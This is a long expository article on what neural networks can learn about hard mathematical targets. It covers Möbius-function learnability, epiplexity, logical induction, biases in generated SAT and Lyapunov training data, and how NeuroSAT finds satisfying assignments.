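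A predictor that always answers 0 has a mean squared error of about 0.608, the share of squarefree numbers. The theorem says that a trained network almost never does noticeably better. For any fixed c > 0 and large enough d, the chance that its error is lower by d^(−c) or more is

- less than d^(−A) for every A, if the input is remainders
- less than exp(−A·d^(1/10)) for some A > 0, if the input is digits.

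The proof relies on a symmetry. A fully connected network's Gaussian starting weights are equally likely to point in any direction, so turning all the inputs around their circles does not change how well it learns. If it could learn the Möbius function, it could learn every rotated version just as well. Pozdnyakov shows that these versions have too little in common for the network to learn them all, using bounds on how strongly the Möbius function correlates with certain wave-like functions. For remainders, Harold Davenport proved the bound needed in 1937. For digits, Pozdnyakov extended results by Ben Green and Jean Bourgain from base 2 to other prime bases.

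The paper notes that its bounds would improve under the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which has since been proved. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records that Levent Alpöge announced a proof on 20 November 2026, found with Anthropic's Claude, and that all 175,187 of its files passed the checks in Lean. For remainders, the largest possible correlation for numbers up to X was previously known only to shrink faster than any power of 1/log X. It is now known to shrink roughly as fast as X^(−1/4) or faster, which is exponential in the number of digits.

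The theorem also covers kernel methods, an older family of learning techniques, and algorithms that use only approximate correlations with the target, if they have the same symmetry. It does not cover other encodings of n or methods that lack the symmetry. This excludes a transformer that learns its own representation of digits and trains on small random batches. It also excludes Lowry-Duda's transformers, though their failure to learn the sign is consistent with the theorem. Pozdnyakov expects such methods to fail too, but has not proved this. The theorem also holds only for "large enough" d, so it may not apply to a network with 100 remainders.

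### Measuring learnable structure

Accuracy alone does not show how much a network had to learn to reach it. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure of this. Consider every program P that assigns probabilities to the data X within a time limit T, and choose the one that minimizes

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

The first term is the program's length in bits. The second is the average number of bits needed to record the data using the program's predictions. For the best program, the first term is the data's epiplexity, the structure that an observer with this much computing time can extract. The second is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random to that observer.

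A pseudorandom generator turns a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from random bits. Finzi and colleagues proved that its output has nearly maximal time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, even though a short program produced it. An efficient observer can therefore learn almost nothing from the output, although one with unlimited time could recover the seed.

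One of their experiments used cellular automata. These are rows of cells, each 0 or 1, in which a fixed rule updates every cell according to its own value and those of its two neighbors. The researchers trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 updates from the starting row. They estimated epiplexity from training, where a simple proxy is the area between the loss curve and its final level. The three rules gave very different results:

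| Rule | Training loss | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Fell quickly, then leveled off | Low | Low |
| 30 | Did not fall | High | Low |
| 54 | Kept falling slowly | Medium | High |

Rule 30 shows how much the measure depends on the observer. A short loop can calculate the answer exactly with 64 × 48 = 3,072 cell updates, but the models learned nothing from the examples. In another experiment, with only 8 updates, a transformer predicted the result of rule 30 as well as possible. It did worse at working out the starting row from the final one, which researchers believe is hard to compute. The estimates also depend on the method. The simple proxy typically gives values several times larger than the more rigorous method, though both tend to rank datasets similarly.

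### Logical induction

These results all concern labels drawn from some distribution. A related question is what probability a reasoner should give to a single mathematical statement before having time to work out whether it is true. Ordinary probability theory is little help, because it gives every provable statement a probability of 1 from the start.

Garrabrant and colleagues offered an idealized answer in *Logical Induction* (2016). They imagined a market in mathematical statements, where a share in a statement pays 1 if the statement is true. Each day, a reasoner sets the prices, which serve as its probabilities, while a slow process of deduction adds to the list of proved statements. The prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount of money.

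The trading strategies play a similar role to the tests in the regularity lemma. Suppose a reasoner kept giving a probability of 30% to statements that turned out true. If an efficient rule could pick out these statements, a trader could buy them all and grow rich. Prices must therefore come to reflect every pattern that such traders can exploit. If no efficient method predicts some very distant digits of π, the reasoner's probability that each is a 7 should approach 10%, even though each digit has a definite value.

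Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm that meets the criterion, but it is far too slow to run in practice. Its guarantees hold only in the long run and do not limit how badly it may do on any particular day. The criterion is a standard for calibrated belief about uncomputed facts, and no result shows that trained networks meet it.

### Existence and training

The regularity lemma proves that a good simple predictor exists, but not that training will find it. Casacuberta and colleagues note that learning such a predictor from labeled examples can be computationally hard even when the target itself is easy to compute. On large parities, ordinary gradient training does no better than guessing, even though a small circuit computes the parity exactly.

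Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) came closer to a result about training in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*. They proved that the network with the lowest possible squared loss among all networks with n nodes is multicalibrated to within √α against tests that networks with k nodes can compute, for all but at most (k + 2)/α values of n. If the network failed one of these tests, adding nodes to correct the failure would lower the loss by more than α, which can happen only a limited number of times. With k = 100 and α = 0.01, there are at most 10,200 exceptional values of n. But the theorem assumes that training has reached the lowest possible loss, and the researchers say explicitly that it does not cover particular algorithms such as stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train networks on small random batches.

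Small instances need separate care because a network may memorize them. A yes-or-no function of 20 bits has about a million values, few enough for a network with several million parameters to store. If the training data include most of the possible inputs, a high score may reflect recall. The lemmas still hold at this size, but a lookup table counts as a simple predictor. A class of tests that includes the table can distinguish every part of the target from coin flips.

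## How does the way labels are produced change the task?

The limits in the previous section all depend on the distribution of inputs. When the target is intractable, that distribution depends on which answers researchers can obtain. Lowry-Duda could label random 13-digit numbers because computers factor them quickly. For harder targets, researchers run a solver on instances small enough to solve, build instances around known answers, or rewrite instances that have already been solved. They also have to decide what to do when a solver runs out of time. Each choice affects which instances end up in the dataset, and some leave the answer visible in the input.

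### Running a solver

The most direct way to produce labels is to generate random instances and solve each one. The labels are then correct, but the solver's running time limits the size of the instances. Gal, Ascher and Haber (2026), in *Target-Aware Data Augmentation for SAT Prediction*, timed this method on random formulas whose clauses each have three literals, meaning variables or negated variables. The formulas came from near the phase transition, the narrow range of clauses per variable in which random formulas switch from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable. Producing a pair of formulas, one satisfiable and one unsatisfiable, took 9 milliseconds with 100 variables, half a second with 200 and 4 seconds with 250. A million pairs with 250 variables would take one processor 47 days. By extrapolation, they estimated that a single pair with 500 variables would take more than a day.

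NeuroSAT, the subject of the next section, learned from formulas that a solver had checked after every added clause.

Small instances can also differ from large ones in ways that mislead a network. The benchmark that Gal and colleagues used has equal numbers of satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas at each level of difficulty. Its formulas with 10 to 40 variables average 4.59 clauses per variable, while those with 200 to 300 average 4.26. A rule that labels formulas with fewer than 4.59 clauses per variable "satisfiable" would therefore give that label to nearly all the large formulas and be right about half the time.

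Some tools can solve only certain kinds of instance, however long they run. Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024), in *Global Lyapunov functions*, studied systems of equations that describe how quantities change over time. Such a system is stable if it stays close to its resting point whenever it starts close enough. One way to prove stability is to find a Lyapunov function, a quantity like energy that is lowest at the resting point and never increases as the system moves. Nobody knows a general method for finding one. Existing solvers handle only small polynomial systems whose Lyapunov function is a sum of squares, so a training set made with them leaves out every other stable system.

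### Building an instance around its answer

A sampler can avoid the search by choosing the answer first. For SAT, it picks an assignment and adds only clauses that this assignment satisfies. The label is correct, but the formula can contain clues about the assignment.

Suppose the sampler draws random three-literal clauses and rejects any that the hidden assignment makes false. Each clause has eight possible patterns of negation, and the assignment rules out only the one in which all three literals are false. In the other seven, 12 of the 21 literals are true, so a variable appears in the form that matches the hidden assignment 57% of the time. At 4.27 clauses per variable, each variable appears about 13 times, and taking the more common form recovers the hidden value for about 70% of variables. If the unsatisfiable formulas come from unrestricted random clauses, they have no such built-in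 imbalance, and a network could use this difference to predict the label without finding an assignment.

Alfarano and colleagues illustrate a more obvious leak with polynomials built from chosen roots. A network given (X − 3)(X − 5)(X − 7) can read off the roots, but they are not visible in the expanded form, X³ − 15X² + 71X − 105.

Alfarano and colleagues had to avoid similar leaks when building stable systems. Take the function V = x² + y². The simplest system that has V as a Lyapunov function moves straight downhill, with x changing at the rate −2x and y at the rate −2y. A network could recover V from this system by integration, which is much easier than the general problem. They therefore multiplied the downhill motion by random non-negative functions and added random motion along the contours of V, where V does not change. Adding contour motion to the example gives the rates −2x − gy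 and −2y + gx, where g can be any function of x and y. V still falls at the rate 4(x² + y²), but V is harder to recognize from the equations.

They then compared networks trained on systems built in this way with networks trained on systems labeled by a solver. One of the solver-labeled sets used barrier functions, which satisfy a slightly weaker condition than Lyapunov functions. The table gives the percentage of systems for which at least one of a network's 50 guesses passed a checker.

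| Training data | Built from answers | Solver-made, Lyapunov | Solver-made, barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million systems built from answers | 100 | 73 | 35 |
| The same, plus 300 solver-made barrier examples | 99 | 83 | 89 |
| 100,000 solver-made Lyapunov examples | 10 | 88 | 28 |
| 300,000 solver-made barrier examples | 15 | 93 | 98 |

The score of 100% on the generator's own data clearly predicted accuracy on the other test sets poorly. Still, the network had learned more than how to run the generator backwards, since otherwise it would have scored close to zero on the solver-made systems. The easiest remedy was to add a few training examples from elsewhere. Adding 300 of them to a million existing examples raised accuracy on the barrier set from 35% to 89%.

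The networks trained on solver-made data did badly on the systems built from answers. Alfarano and colleagues suggest that these networks' training sets were too small. System size probably mattered too, because half of the systems built from answers had four or five equations, while the solver-made ones had at most three.

### Rewriting solved instances

Some changes to a solved instance leave its answer known. Geisler, Sommer and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, prove that three kinds of edit preserve a formula's label:

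- In a satisfiable formula with a known satisfying assignment, an editor can add or remove literals as long as every clause keeps one that the assignment makes true.
- In an unsatisfiable formula, an editor can delete literals as long as every clause keeps at least one. This only makes the clauses stricter.
- In an unsatisfiable formula, an editor can add, remove or change clauses as long as some unsatisfiable group of clauses remains.

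Geisler and colleagues searched for edits to formulas that would make a trained network answer wrongly, and found that small edits were often enough. Training on these edited formulas adds cases that the original sampler would rarely or never have produced.

Later work trains the rewriter. *The Two-Hump Problem* (2026) concerns presentations, which describe a mathematical group by generators and equations. A solver has to reduce a presentation to a trivial form using a fixed set of moves. The rewriter, a second player, transforms a presentation that the solver has already reduced and earns its main reward when the solver fails to reduce the new version. The new presentation can still be reduced in principle, so the label stays "yes". This produces hard instances with correct labels, but all of them are derived from instances that had already been solved, and none has the answer "no".

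In *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), a trained model generates new problems and their answers, and a verifier selects which pairs to keep. Some of the accepted problems were harder than any in the original data. The bias comes from the verifier, which excludes problems from the training set if it cannot confirm their answers.

### Treating a timeout as "no"

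When a solver or checker runs out of time, researchers sometimes record the result as a "no" or a failure. Alfarano and colleagues measured how often this would be a mistake by running their two checkers on Lyapunov functions that were correct by construction. With a ten-minute limit, a general checker timed out on 17.4% of the functions, and a checker specialized in sums of squares timed out on 10.4%. With an hour, the figures fell to 5.9% and 4.7%. Neither checker rejected a correct function. Since they counted timeouts as wrong answers, Alfarano and colleagues may have reported lower accuracy than their networks achieved.

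Timeouts do more damage when they enter the training labels. Suppose half of all instances have the answer "yes" and a solver times out on 17.4% of those. If the timeouts become "no" labels, about 15% of all "no" labels are false. A predictor that was always correct would score only 91.3% against these labels. A network could score higher by learning which "yes" instances take the solver a long time. The problem is especially serious for program termination, because a program that has not stopped yet may just be slow.

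Discarding the timeouts avoids false labels, but it removes the hardest instances from both the training and test sets. The reported accuracy then applies only to instances that existing tools could settle.

### Why an efficient sampler must miss instances

A better sampler can reduce these biases, but Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020) proved in *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach* that no efficient sampler can remove them completely. Their theorem covers NP-hard problems, to which every problem in NP can be translated in polynomial time, and assumes that NP and coNP differ. If they do, a polynomial-time sampler that always gives correct labels must miss some instances, and the instances it can produce form an easier problem.

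For SAT, the proof goes as follows:

1. A sampler is a program that turns a string r of random bits into a formula and its label. Because it runs in polynomial time, it can read only polynomially many bits.
2. Suppose that it could produce every formula. Then for each unsatisfiable formula, some string r would make it output that formula with the label "unsatisfiable".
3. Anyone given r could rerun the sampler and confirm that this formula and this label come out. Since the labels are always correct, r would be a short certificate that the formula is unsatisfiable.
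4. Every unsatisfiable formula would then have a short certificate, so SAT would be in coNP. Every problem in NP translates into SAT, so NP would equal coNP.

The argument relies only on the unsatisfiable formulas. A simple sampler can produce every satisfiable formula by choosing a random assignment and then random clauses that the assignment satisfies. The missing instances must therefore include infinitely many unsatisfiable formulas, because a sampler could store any finite list of exceptions.

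For any formula the sampler can produce, the random bits used to generate it prove its label, whether yes or no, so the sampled task is in both NP and coNP. If every problem in NP could be translated into this restricted task, NP would equal coNP. So unless the two are equal, the network is training on a task that is not NP-hard, even though the general problem is.

The theorem still applies after label-preserving edits, because an efficient sampler followed by efficient edits is itself an efficient sampler. With the edits, the sampler covers more formulas, but not all of them.

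In an extreme case described by Yehuda and colleagues, the sampled task is trivial because the first bit of the input gives away the label. Suppose every formula begins with an extra bit that doesn't affect whether it is satisfiable. The full problem is still as hard as SAT. But if a sampler puts a 1 in front of its satisfiable formulas and a 0 in front of the others, a network can score 100% by reading that bit. A test set from the same sampler would not reveal this shortcut, though the network would do no better than chance on formulas with random first bits.

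### The database-query experiment

To see how much such biases matter in practice, Yehuda and colleagues studied conjunctive query containment, an NP-complete problem about databases. A conjunctive query asks for all entries that meet a list of conditions joined by "and". Query A is contained in query B if B returns everything A returns, whatever the database holds. For example, "employees who manage someone in their own department" is contained in "employees who manage someone", but not the reverse. When A is contained in B, a short certificate can prove it by mapping each variable in B to one in A so that every condition in B becomes a condition in A.

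The network built by Yehuda and colleagues reached 94.2% accuracy on pairs of queries from the generator that had produced its training data. They also enumerated all 537,477,120 pairs of small queries to get a test set that no generator had selected. Always answering "not contained" is right for more than 90% of these pairs, so a harder set with equal numbers of both answers is a more useful test. They concluded that common ways of generating data lead researchers to overestimate their models' accuracy.

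The imbalance would matter even if the network's accuracy did not fall. Suppose the network were right on 94.2% of contained pairs and 94.2% of the others, and that 10% of all pairs were contained. About 36% of its "contained" answers would still be wrong, because the other pairs outnumber the contained ones nine to one.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is about coverage, and a network can be useful without it. The missing instances might be so rare that no user ever meets one, or they might be exactly the ones that matter, and the proof does not distinguish these cases. Alfarano and colleagues' results show how much depends on the use. Their network trained on solver-made barrier examples solved only 15% of the systems built from answers. But on random polynomial systems with two or three equations, it found a valid function for 11.7%, almost the same as the 11.8% for the network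 trained mostly on systems built from answers. (Many of the random systems were probably unstable, so no method could have come close to 100%.)

The theorem also does not apply to samplers that take exponential time, which researchers can run on small instances. Geisler and colleagues describe the choice between efficient but incomplete generators and complete but slow ones as a Catch-22. They argue that the concern extends to slow generators when the sample is sparse, because an efficient generator could have produced the same data. Samples are certainly sparse, since even a billion training examples cover almost none of the more than 10^1600 formulas with 100 variables and 426 clauses. But this argument is weaker than the theorem. If a solver labels a random sample, accuracy on a held-out part of that sample is an unbiased estimate of accuracy on the distribution it came from. It does not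 show how well the network does on kinds of formula that are rare in that distribution.

A problem that is easier than NP-hard may still be intractable. The random bits used to generate an instance prove its label, but finding them may be hard. Bogdanov and Trevisan explain that cryptography relies on this difficulty. A one-way function f is quick to compute but hard to invert on random inputs. A sampler can choose a random x, compute f(x), and generate the problem of finding an input that gives this output. The sampler already has a solution, x, but no efficient algorithm can reliably find one from f(x). Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, or even that P ≠ NP would imply that they do.

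Yes-or-no labels can work the same way. A sampler could multiply two large random primes and label the product by whether the smaller prime leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. Anyone who knows the primes can verify either label. But if the primes are large enough, no published method predicts the label from the product much better than chance. An efficient sampler with perfect labels can therefore produce a task that a network solves by reading one bit, or one from which it can learn almost nothing. The sampler theorem does not determine which efficiently sampled distributions are hard, a question studied in average-case complexity.

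### Matching the training data to a target

If no efficient sampler can cover everything, one option is to imitate the formulas the network will be used on. Gal and colleagues measured several statistics of a benchmark, including the number of literals per clause and how unevenly the variables occur. For satisfiable formulas, their sampler picks a hidden assignment and builds clauses to match these statistics. It also controls how many literals in each clause the assignment makes true, which removes the mismatch that ordinary planting creates. The sampler produces a pair of formulas with 500 variables in 19 milliseconds, a task they estimated would take a solver more than a day.

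They compared this with ordinary generated data, which was not matched to the benchmark. Its satisfiable formulas had a planted assignment, and its unsatisfiable ones had a planted contradiction. A network trained on the ordinary data stayed near chance on the benchmark's small formulas, however many examples it saw. With matched data, accuracy rose from near chance to 64% after 10,000 examples. The test set had only 200 formulas, so the standard error is about 3.4 percentage points. The result is strong enough to show that the network learned something, but not to confirm that a special component in the network helped, because the network still scored 60.5% without it, only seven fewer correct answers.

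The matched data still contain an obvious leak. To make an unsatisfiable formula with three literals per clause, the sampler picks three variables and adds all eight possible clauses on them. Every assignment breaks one of the eight, so the formula is unsatisfiable whatever other clauses the sampler adds. A program could therefore classify the generated data perfectly by checking for such a group. These groups almost never occur by chance in the benchmark, so the program would label nearly every formula there satisfiable and score about 50%. The sampler also illustrates the theorem, since it cannot produce most unsatisfiable formulas. For example, it cannot produce the office example with the added rule that Cy is out, because that contradiction involves all the rules together.

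The network's 64% shows that it did not rely only on the planted contradiction. Matching the other statistics presumably led it to learn features that also help predict the benchmark's labels. Matched data also helped slightly with finding assignments. When Gal and colleagues added 40,000 generated formulas to the benchmark's own 1,600, the network's assignments went from satisfying 94.3% of the clauses in small satisfiable formulas to satisfying 95.1%. A random assignment satisfies 87.5% of three-literal clauses on average, and a solution must satisfy every clause.

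Gal and colleagues acknowledge that a model may fit regularities of their generator, and that matching a few statistics does not reproduce the hidden structure of industrial formulas. Matching also requires a sample of the target formulas. It is useful when a researcher knows what kind of formulas a network will be used on but cannot label enough of them, and it does not ensure that the network will work on other kinds.

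## What do networks trained to predict satisfiability learn?

A network can predict satisfiability by detecting statistical features that satisfiable formulas tend to have, or by finding a satisfying assignment. Which of these it learns depends heavily on its training data. The best-studied example is NeuroSAT, which was trained on formulas labeled only as satisfiable or unsatisfiable but learned to find assignments. Researchers can read these assignments out of the network and check them, so there is little doubt that it finds them, but it is less clear how.

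### What a few features achieve

Near the phase transition, about half of random formulas are satisfiable, and the clause count doesn't help predict which ones if all formulas of a given size have the same number of clauses. In *Predicting Satisfiability at the Phase Transition*, Xu, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2012) still predicted satisfiability there with about 70% to 75% accuracy. They generated 1,000 formulas at each of 21 sizes, from 100 to 600 variables, with three literals in every clause. They computed 61 polynomial-time features of each formula and trained sets of 99 decision trees that predict by majority vote.

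Two of the features did most of the work. One measures how unevenly variables appear in their plain and negated forms. If variable i appears P_i times plain and N_i times negated, the feature is

(2/n) × the sum over all n variables of |1/2 − P_i/(P_i + N_i)|.

This is 0 if every variable appears equally often in both forms, and 1 if every variable appears in only one form. A formula with a value of 1 is easy to satisfy, because each variable can take the value that makes all its literals true.

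The other feature comes from a relaxed version of the problem, in which a variable can take any value between 0 (false) and 1 (true). The literal "not x" then counts as 1 − x, and the literals in each clause must add up to at least 1. Finding values that meet these conditions and maximize the total over all clauses is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. Xu and colleagues measured the distance from each variable's value to the nearer of 0 and 1. The feature is the standard deviation of these distances divided by their mean.

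A small decision tree based on these two features was right more than 65% of the time at every size, although it was trained only on formulas with 100 variables. It predicts "satisfiable" if the second feature is above average for formulas of that size. Otherwise, it predicts "unsatisfiable" if the plain and negated forms are well balanced and "satisfiable" if they are not. Xu and colleagues conjectured that the tree stays better than chance however large the formulas get. *Improving SAT-solving with Machine Learning* (Wu, 2017) also reached 70% accuracy on random formulas with 300 variables, using ten features and logistic regression, which gives each feature a fixed weight.

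An accuracy of 70% at the phase transition is therefore no evidence that a network has found any assignments.

### How NeuroSAT works

Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*, designed training data to make such features useless. Their network, NeuroSAT, is a message-passing network, which runs on a graph whose nodes repeatedly update their states from their neighbors' states. The graph has one node for each literal and one for each clause. The office example from the first section, (x or y or z) and (not x or z) and (not y or z), has six literal nodes and three clause nodes. One kind of edge links each clause to every literal it contains, and another links each literal to its negation.

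Each node holds a vector of 128 numbers. All literals start with the same vector, and all clauses start with another. Each round of message passing then has two steps:

1. Each clause's vector changes according to the sum of the messages from its literals.
2. Each literal's vector changes according to the sum of the messages from its clauses, together with the current vector of its negation.

In symbols, with l for a literal and c for a clause, the updates are

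c ← U(memory of c, sum of A(l) over all literals l in c)

l ← V(memory of l, vector of not-l, sum of B(c) over all clauses c that contain l).

A and B are small networks that turn vectors into messages. U and V are LSTMs, a type of network that carries a memory from one round to the next. In the office example, z appears in all three clauses and "not z" in none, so their vectors differ after one round. Later rounds spread information further across the graph.

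After 26 rounds, another small network turns each literal's vector into a single number, called its vote. The average vote determines the probability that NeuroSAT gives to "satisfiable". All literals share the same learned functions, as do all clauses, so one trained network can run on formulas of any size and for any number of rounds. The design also makes the answer independent of the order of the clauses and the names of the variables.

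To make training data, Selsam and colleagues added random clauses to a formula one at a time, running a solver after each addition, until the formula became unsatisfiable. They then negated one literal in the last clause, which always makes the formula satisfiable again. Because the whole formula was unsatisfiable, any assignment that satisfies the earlier clauses makes every literal in the last clause false, so negating any one of those literals makes the clause true.

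The two versions form a training pair with opposite labels. A formula with 40 variables has almost 200 clauses and about a thousand literal occurrences. Only one of those occurrences differs between the two versions, so their counts and averages are almost identical. The pairs are also hard because each unsatisfiable formula has an assignment that violates only one clause, so finding an assignment that is nearly right does not determine the label. Selsam and colleagues also tried an LSTM that received the formula as a list of clauses instead of a graph, and its accuracy was no better than 50% even on its training data.

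### Evidence that NeuroSAT finds assignments

Selsam and colleagues trained NeuroSAT on millions of formulas with 10 to 40 variables and tested it on new ones with 40.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on all formulas | 85% |
| Accuracy on unsatisfiable formulas | 96% |
| Accuracy on satisfiable formulas | 73% |
| Satisfiable formulas with an assignment decoded from the network | 70% |

For the first several rounds, almost every literal votes weakly for "unsatisfiable". On formulas that NeuroSAT correctly labels satisfiable, a few scattered literals then start to vote for "satisfiable". Soon afterwards, all the literals vote strongly for "satisfiable", and their votes stop changing. On the other formulas, the votes remain weakly "unsatisfiable" for as long as the network runs.

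Selsam and colleagues inferred that NeuroSAT searches for a satisfying assignment and answers "unsatisfiable" by default until it finds one. This would explain why the default vote is weak. If half the formulas are satisfiable, and the search succeeds on 73% of those and never on unsatisfiable ones, then about 79% of the formulas without a result are unsatisfiable. A calibrated network should therefore give "unsatisfiable" only moderate confidence when it has found no assignment.

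The decoded assignments are the best evidence. When the votes switch, the literals' vectors separate into two clusters. Selsam and colleagues identified the clusters with a standard method, set the literals in one to true and those in the other to false, and then tried the reverse. One of these two assignments satisfied the formula in 70% of satisfiable cases, nearly as often as the network answered "satisfiable". Two random guesses would almost never work, since 40 variables have about a trillion assignments. The clustering method wasn't trained on correct assignments either, so it could not have learned to solve the formulas itself.

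This shows that the network computes assignments, but not that its answer depends on them. Hůla, Mojžíšek and Janota tested this in *Understanding GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability through Approximation Algorithms* (2024), using a simplified NeuroSAT they had trained. They replaced the voting step with a rule that labeled a formula "satisfiable" if its literals formed two sufficiently distinct clusters. Accuracy stayed at 85%. The clusters therefore contain enough information to explain the network's performance, but the test does not prove that the voting step uses them.

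NeuroSAT answers "satisfiable" for 4% of unsatisfiable formulas, which have no satisfying assignment, so it is also slightly too strong to say that it gives this answer only after finding one.

### The same network with other training data

NeuroSAT's behavior is not built into its architecture. Selsam and colleagues trained the same architecture on pairs of formulas. The unsatisfiable formula in each pair contained one of three small contradictions, with three to nine clauses. For example, the rules "Ann has the desk", "Ben has the desk" and "Ann and Ben do not both have the desk" form such a contradiction. The satisfiable formula contained the same group of clauses with one literal negated, which removed the contradiction.

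The resulting network, NeuroUNSAT, classified every test formula correctly. When a formula contained a contradiction, the network's votes became strongly "unsatisfiable", and the literals involved formed their own cluster 98% of the time. It had learned to detect evidence of unsatisfiability, but only in three forms. Selsam and colleagues write that, as far as they know, it was only memorizing these patterns, and they did not expect it to recognize other contradictions. Its 100% accuracy therefore shows less general ability than NeuroSAT's 85%.

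In another experiment, they trained the architecture to predict, for each literal, whether some satisfying assignment makes it true. This network made reasonable predictions within a few rounds, with no sudden switch. It sometimes predicted such an assignment when none existed, and sometimes missed one that did.

In *Predicting Propositional Satisfiability via End-to-End Learning* (2020), Cameron, Chen and colleagues trained NeuroSAT's architecture on the kind of random formulas that Xu and colleagues had used. Averaged over sizes from 100 to 600 variables, it scored 77% when trained on labels alone and 79% when also trained on satisfying assignments. Decision trees using the 61 hand-made features scored 73%, so neural networks can use information that those features miss.

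This need not involve a search. A different network, with eight layers, also averaged 79% when its training included assignments. Solvers take hours on the largest of these formulas, so eight layers are unlikely to have found assignments for most of the satisfiable ones. The network more plausibly learned better statistical features, since these formulas did not come in matched pairs. Cameron and colleagues also tried a network designed for images, whose output can depend on the order of the variables and clauses, but its accuracy never exceeded 50.5%.

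### Support

*Concept Learning in the Wild* (Shoham, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) examined how NeuroSAT finds its assignments and found that the network's vectors reflect support, a quantity already used to design SAT algorithms. A variable's support is the number of clauses in which its literal is the only true one. These are the satisfied clauses that would become unsatisfied if the variable's value changed.

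Suppose that only Cy is in the office, so x and y are false and z is true. In the clause (x or y or z), z is the only true literal, so Cy supports this clause. In (not x or z) and (not y or z), both literals are true, so no variable supports either clause. Cy therefore has a support of 1, and Ann and Ben each have 0. If Cy left, the first clause would become false, but Ann or Ben could come in without making any clause false.

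Shoham and colleagues ran NeuroSAT for 500 rounds on satisfiable random formulas and analyzed the vectors with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. The first direction, or component, accounted for about 90% of the variation and the second for about 8%. The sign of a literal's vector along the first component gave the literal's current truth value, and its distance from zero reflected the variable's support. The following figures are for successful runs on formulas with 3.75 to 4.25 clauses per variable.

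| Support | Typical distance from zero | Share of cases within this range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1.5 | 81% |
| 1 | 1.6 to 2.8 | 76% |
| 2 | 2.4 to 3.0 | 84% |
| 3 | 2.6 to 3.2 | 92% |

The ranges overlap above zero, so the component separates low support from high support better than it gives an exact count. The pattern was weaker in failed runs. Among variables with a support of 1, 76% were within the expected range in successful runs, compared with 60% in failed runs that ended close to a solution and 43% in those that ended far from one.

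These correlations have more than one possible explanation. The network may use support to select which variables to change. Alternatively, the distance from zero may measure some other kind of confidence in a variable's value, which rises with support because well-supported values are usually right. A direct test would change a literal's position along the first component during a run and check whether the network treats the variable differently in later rounds.

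Shoham and colleagues ran one test that changed the input. They took formulas with 1,000 variables and chose three variables that each keep a fixed value in every satisfying assignment. They then added a clause that is violated when all three take those values, which made the formula unsatisfiable. The formula had about 15,000 clauses, but adding this one moved the vectors of the three variables into the low-support range. Adding a similar clause with three less constrained variables left the formula satisfiable and had no such effect. This is stronger evidence that the vectors track conflicts between clauses, but the researchers judged the pattern by eye from 100 plots, and the test does not isolate support as the cause.

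### NeuroSAT as a textbook algorithm

Shoham and colleagues summarized NeuroSAT's behavior as a short algorithm:

1. Give each variable the value that makes more of its literals true. After one round, NeuroSAT's assignment matched this majority rule almost exactly.
2. Work out the support of every variable, which takes up to about 30 rounds.
3. Keep changing the values of variables, mostly those with low support. In this phase, NeuroSAT changed fewer than two variables per round on average.

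The last phase resembles WalkSAT, a method that starts with a random assignment, then repeatedly picks a broken clause and changes the value of one of its variables. If that variable has a support of 0, the change repairs the clause without breaking any other. Shoham and colleagues modified WalkSAT to change a variable with a support of 0 two thirds of the time and one with a support of 1 the rest of the time. On 40 formulas with 1,500 variables each, the modified version approached a satisfying assignment about 1.5 times as fast as ordinary WalkSAT.

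This shows that support is useful for solving formulas, which algorithm designers already knew, but not that NeuroSAT uses support in the same way. Shoham and colleagues say that their algorithm captures guiding principles and is not an exact copy. It also leaves out how NeuroSAT chooses the tens of variables it changes in each of the first 30 rounds, an important part of the process about which they make no claim.

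They also tried to show that other networks could learn the same concepts. A much simpler network failed to learn from satisfiability labels but succeeded when trained to imitate a compressed version of NeuroSAT's vectors. They describe its accuracy as identical to NeuroSAT's, but their detailed results show a gap on the harder formulas. The simpler network solved 45% of random satisfiable formulas at 4.0 clauses per variable, compared with NeuroSAT's 67%, and 16% at 4.25, compared with 43%. The vectors contain information that another network can use, but the simpler network loses some of NeuroSAT's ability.

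### A continuous version of the problem

Hůla and colleagues proposed a different explanation, in which NeuroSAT gradually improves a continuous version of the problem. The starting point is MaxSAT, the problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible. Give each variable x_i a number y_i, which is 1 or −1, and let another such number, y_0, stand for "true". The variable is true if y_i = y_0 and false otherwise. The clause (x_i or x_j) then has the value

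(3 + y_0·y_i + y_0·y_j − y_i·y_j) / 4,

which is 1 if the clause is satisfied and 0 if both literals are false. Adding these values for all clauses gives the number of satisfied clauses.

A semidefinite relaxation replaces each number with a vector of length 1 and each product with an inner product, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Variables can then move gradually between true and false, and efficient methods can find the vectors that maximize the total. A simple rule recovers an assignment by setting a variable to true if its vector has a positive inner product with y_0. If the formula is satisfiable, maximizing the total tends to push the vectors into two clusters, much like NeuroSAT's.

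To test the comparison, Hůla and colleagues ran their simplified NeuroSAT on several hundred random formulas with at most two literals per clause, for which the total is easy to write down. They used the average vector of true literals as y_0 and calculated the total after every round. The total rose as the network ran but stayed below the value a semidefinite solver reached. Optimizing further from the network's final vectors closed most of the gap. The biggest changes involved y_0, so their estimate of that vector may account for part of the gap.

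This evidence is also correlational, and it does not single out the semidefinite method, because almost any procedure that gradually improves an assignment would tend to raise this total, including one that changes a single variable at a time. Hůla and colleagues also trained the network directly on a relaxed MaxSAT objective. It reached 73% accuracy, compared with 85% when trained on satisfiability labels. The architecture can therefore learn to optimize the relaxation, but training on the labels led to a more accurate method.

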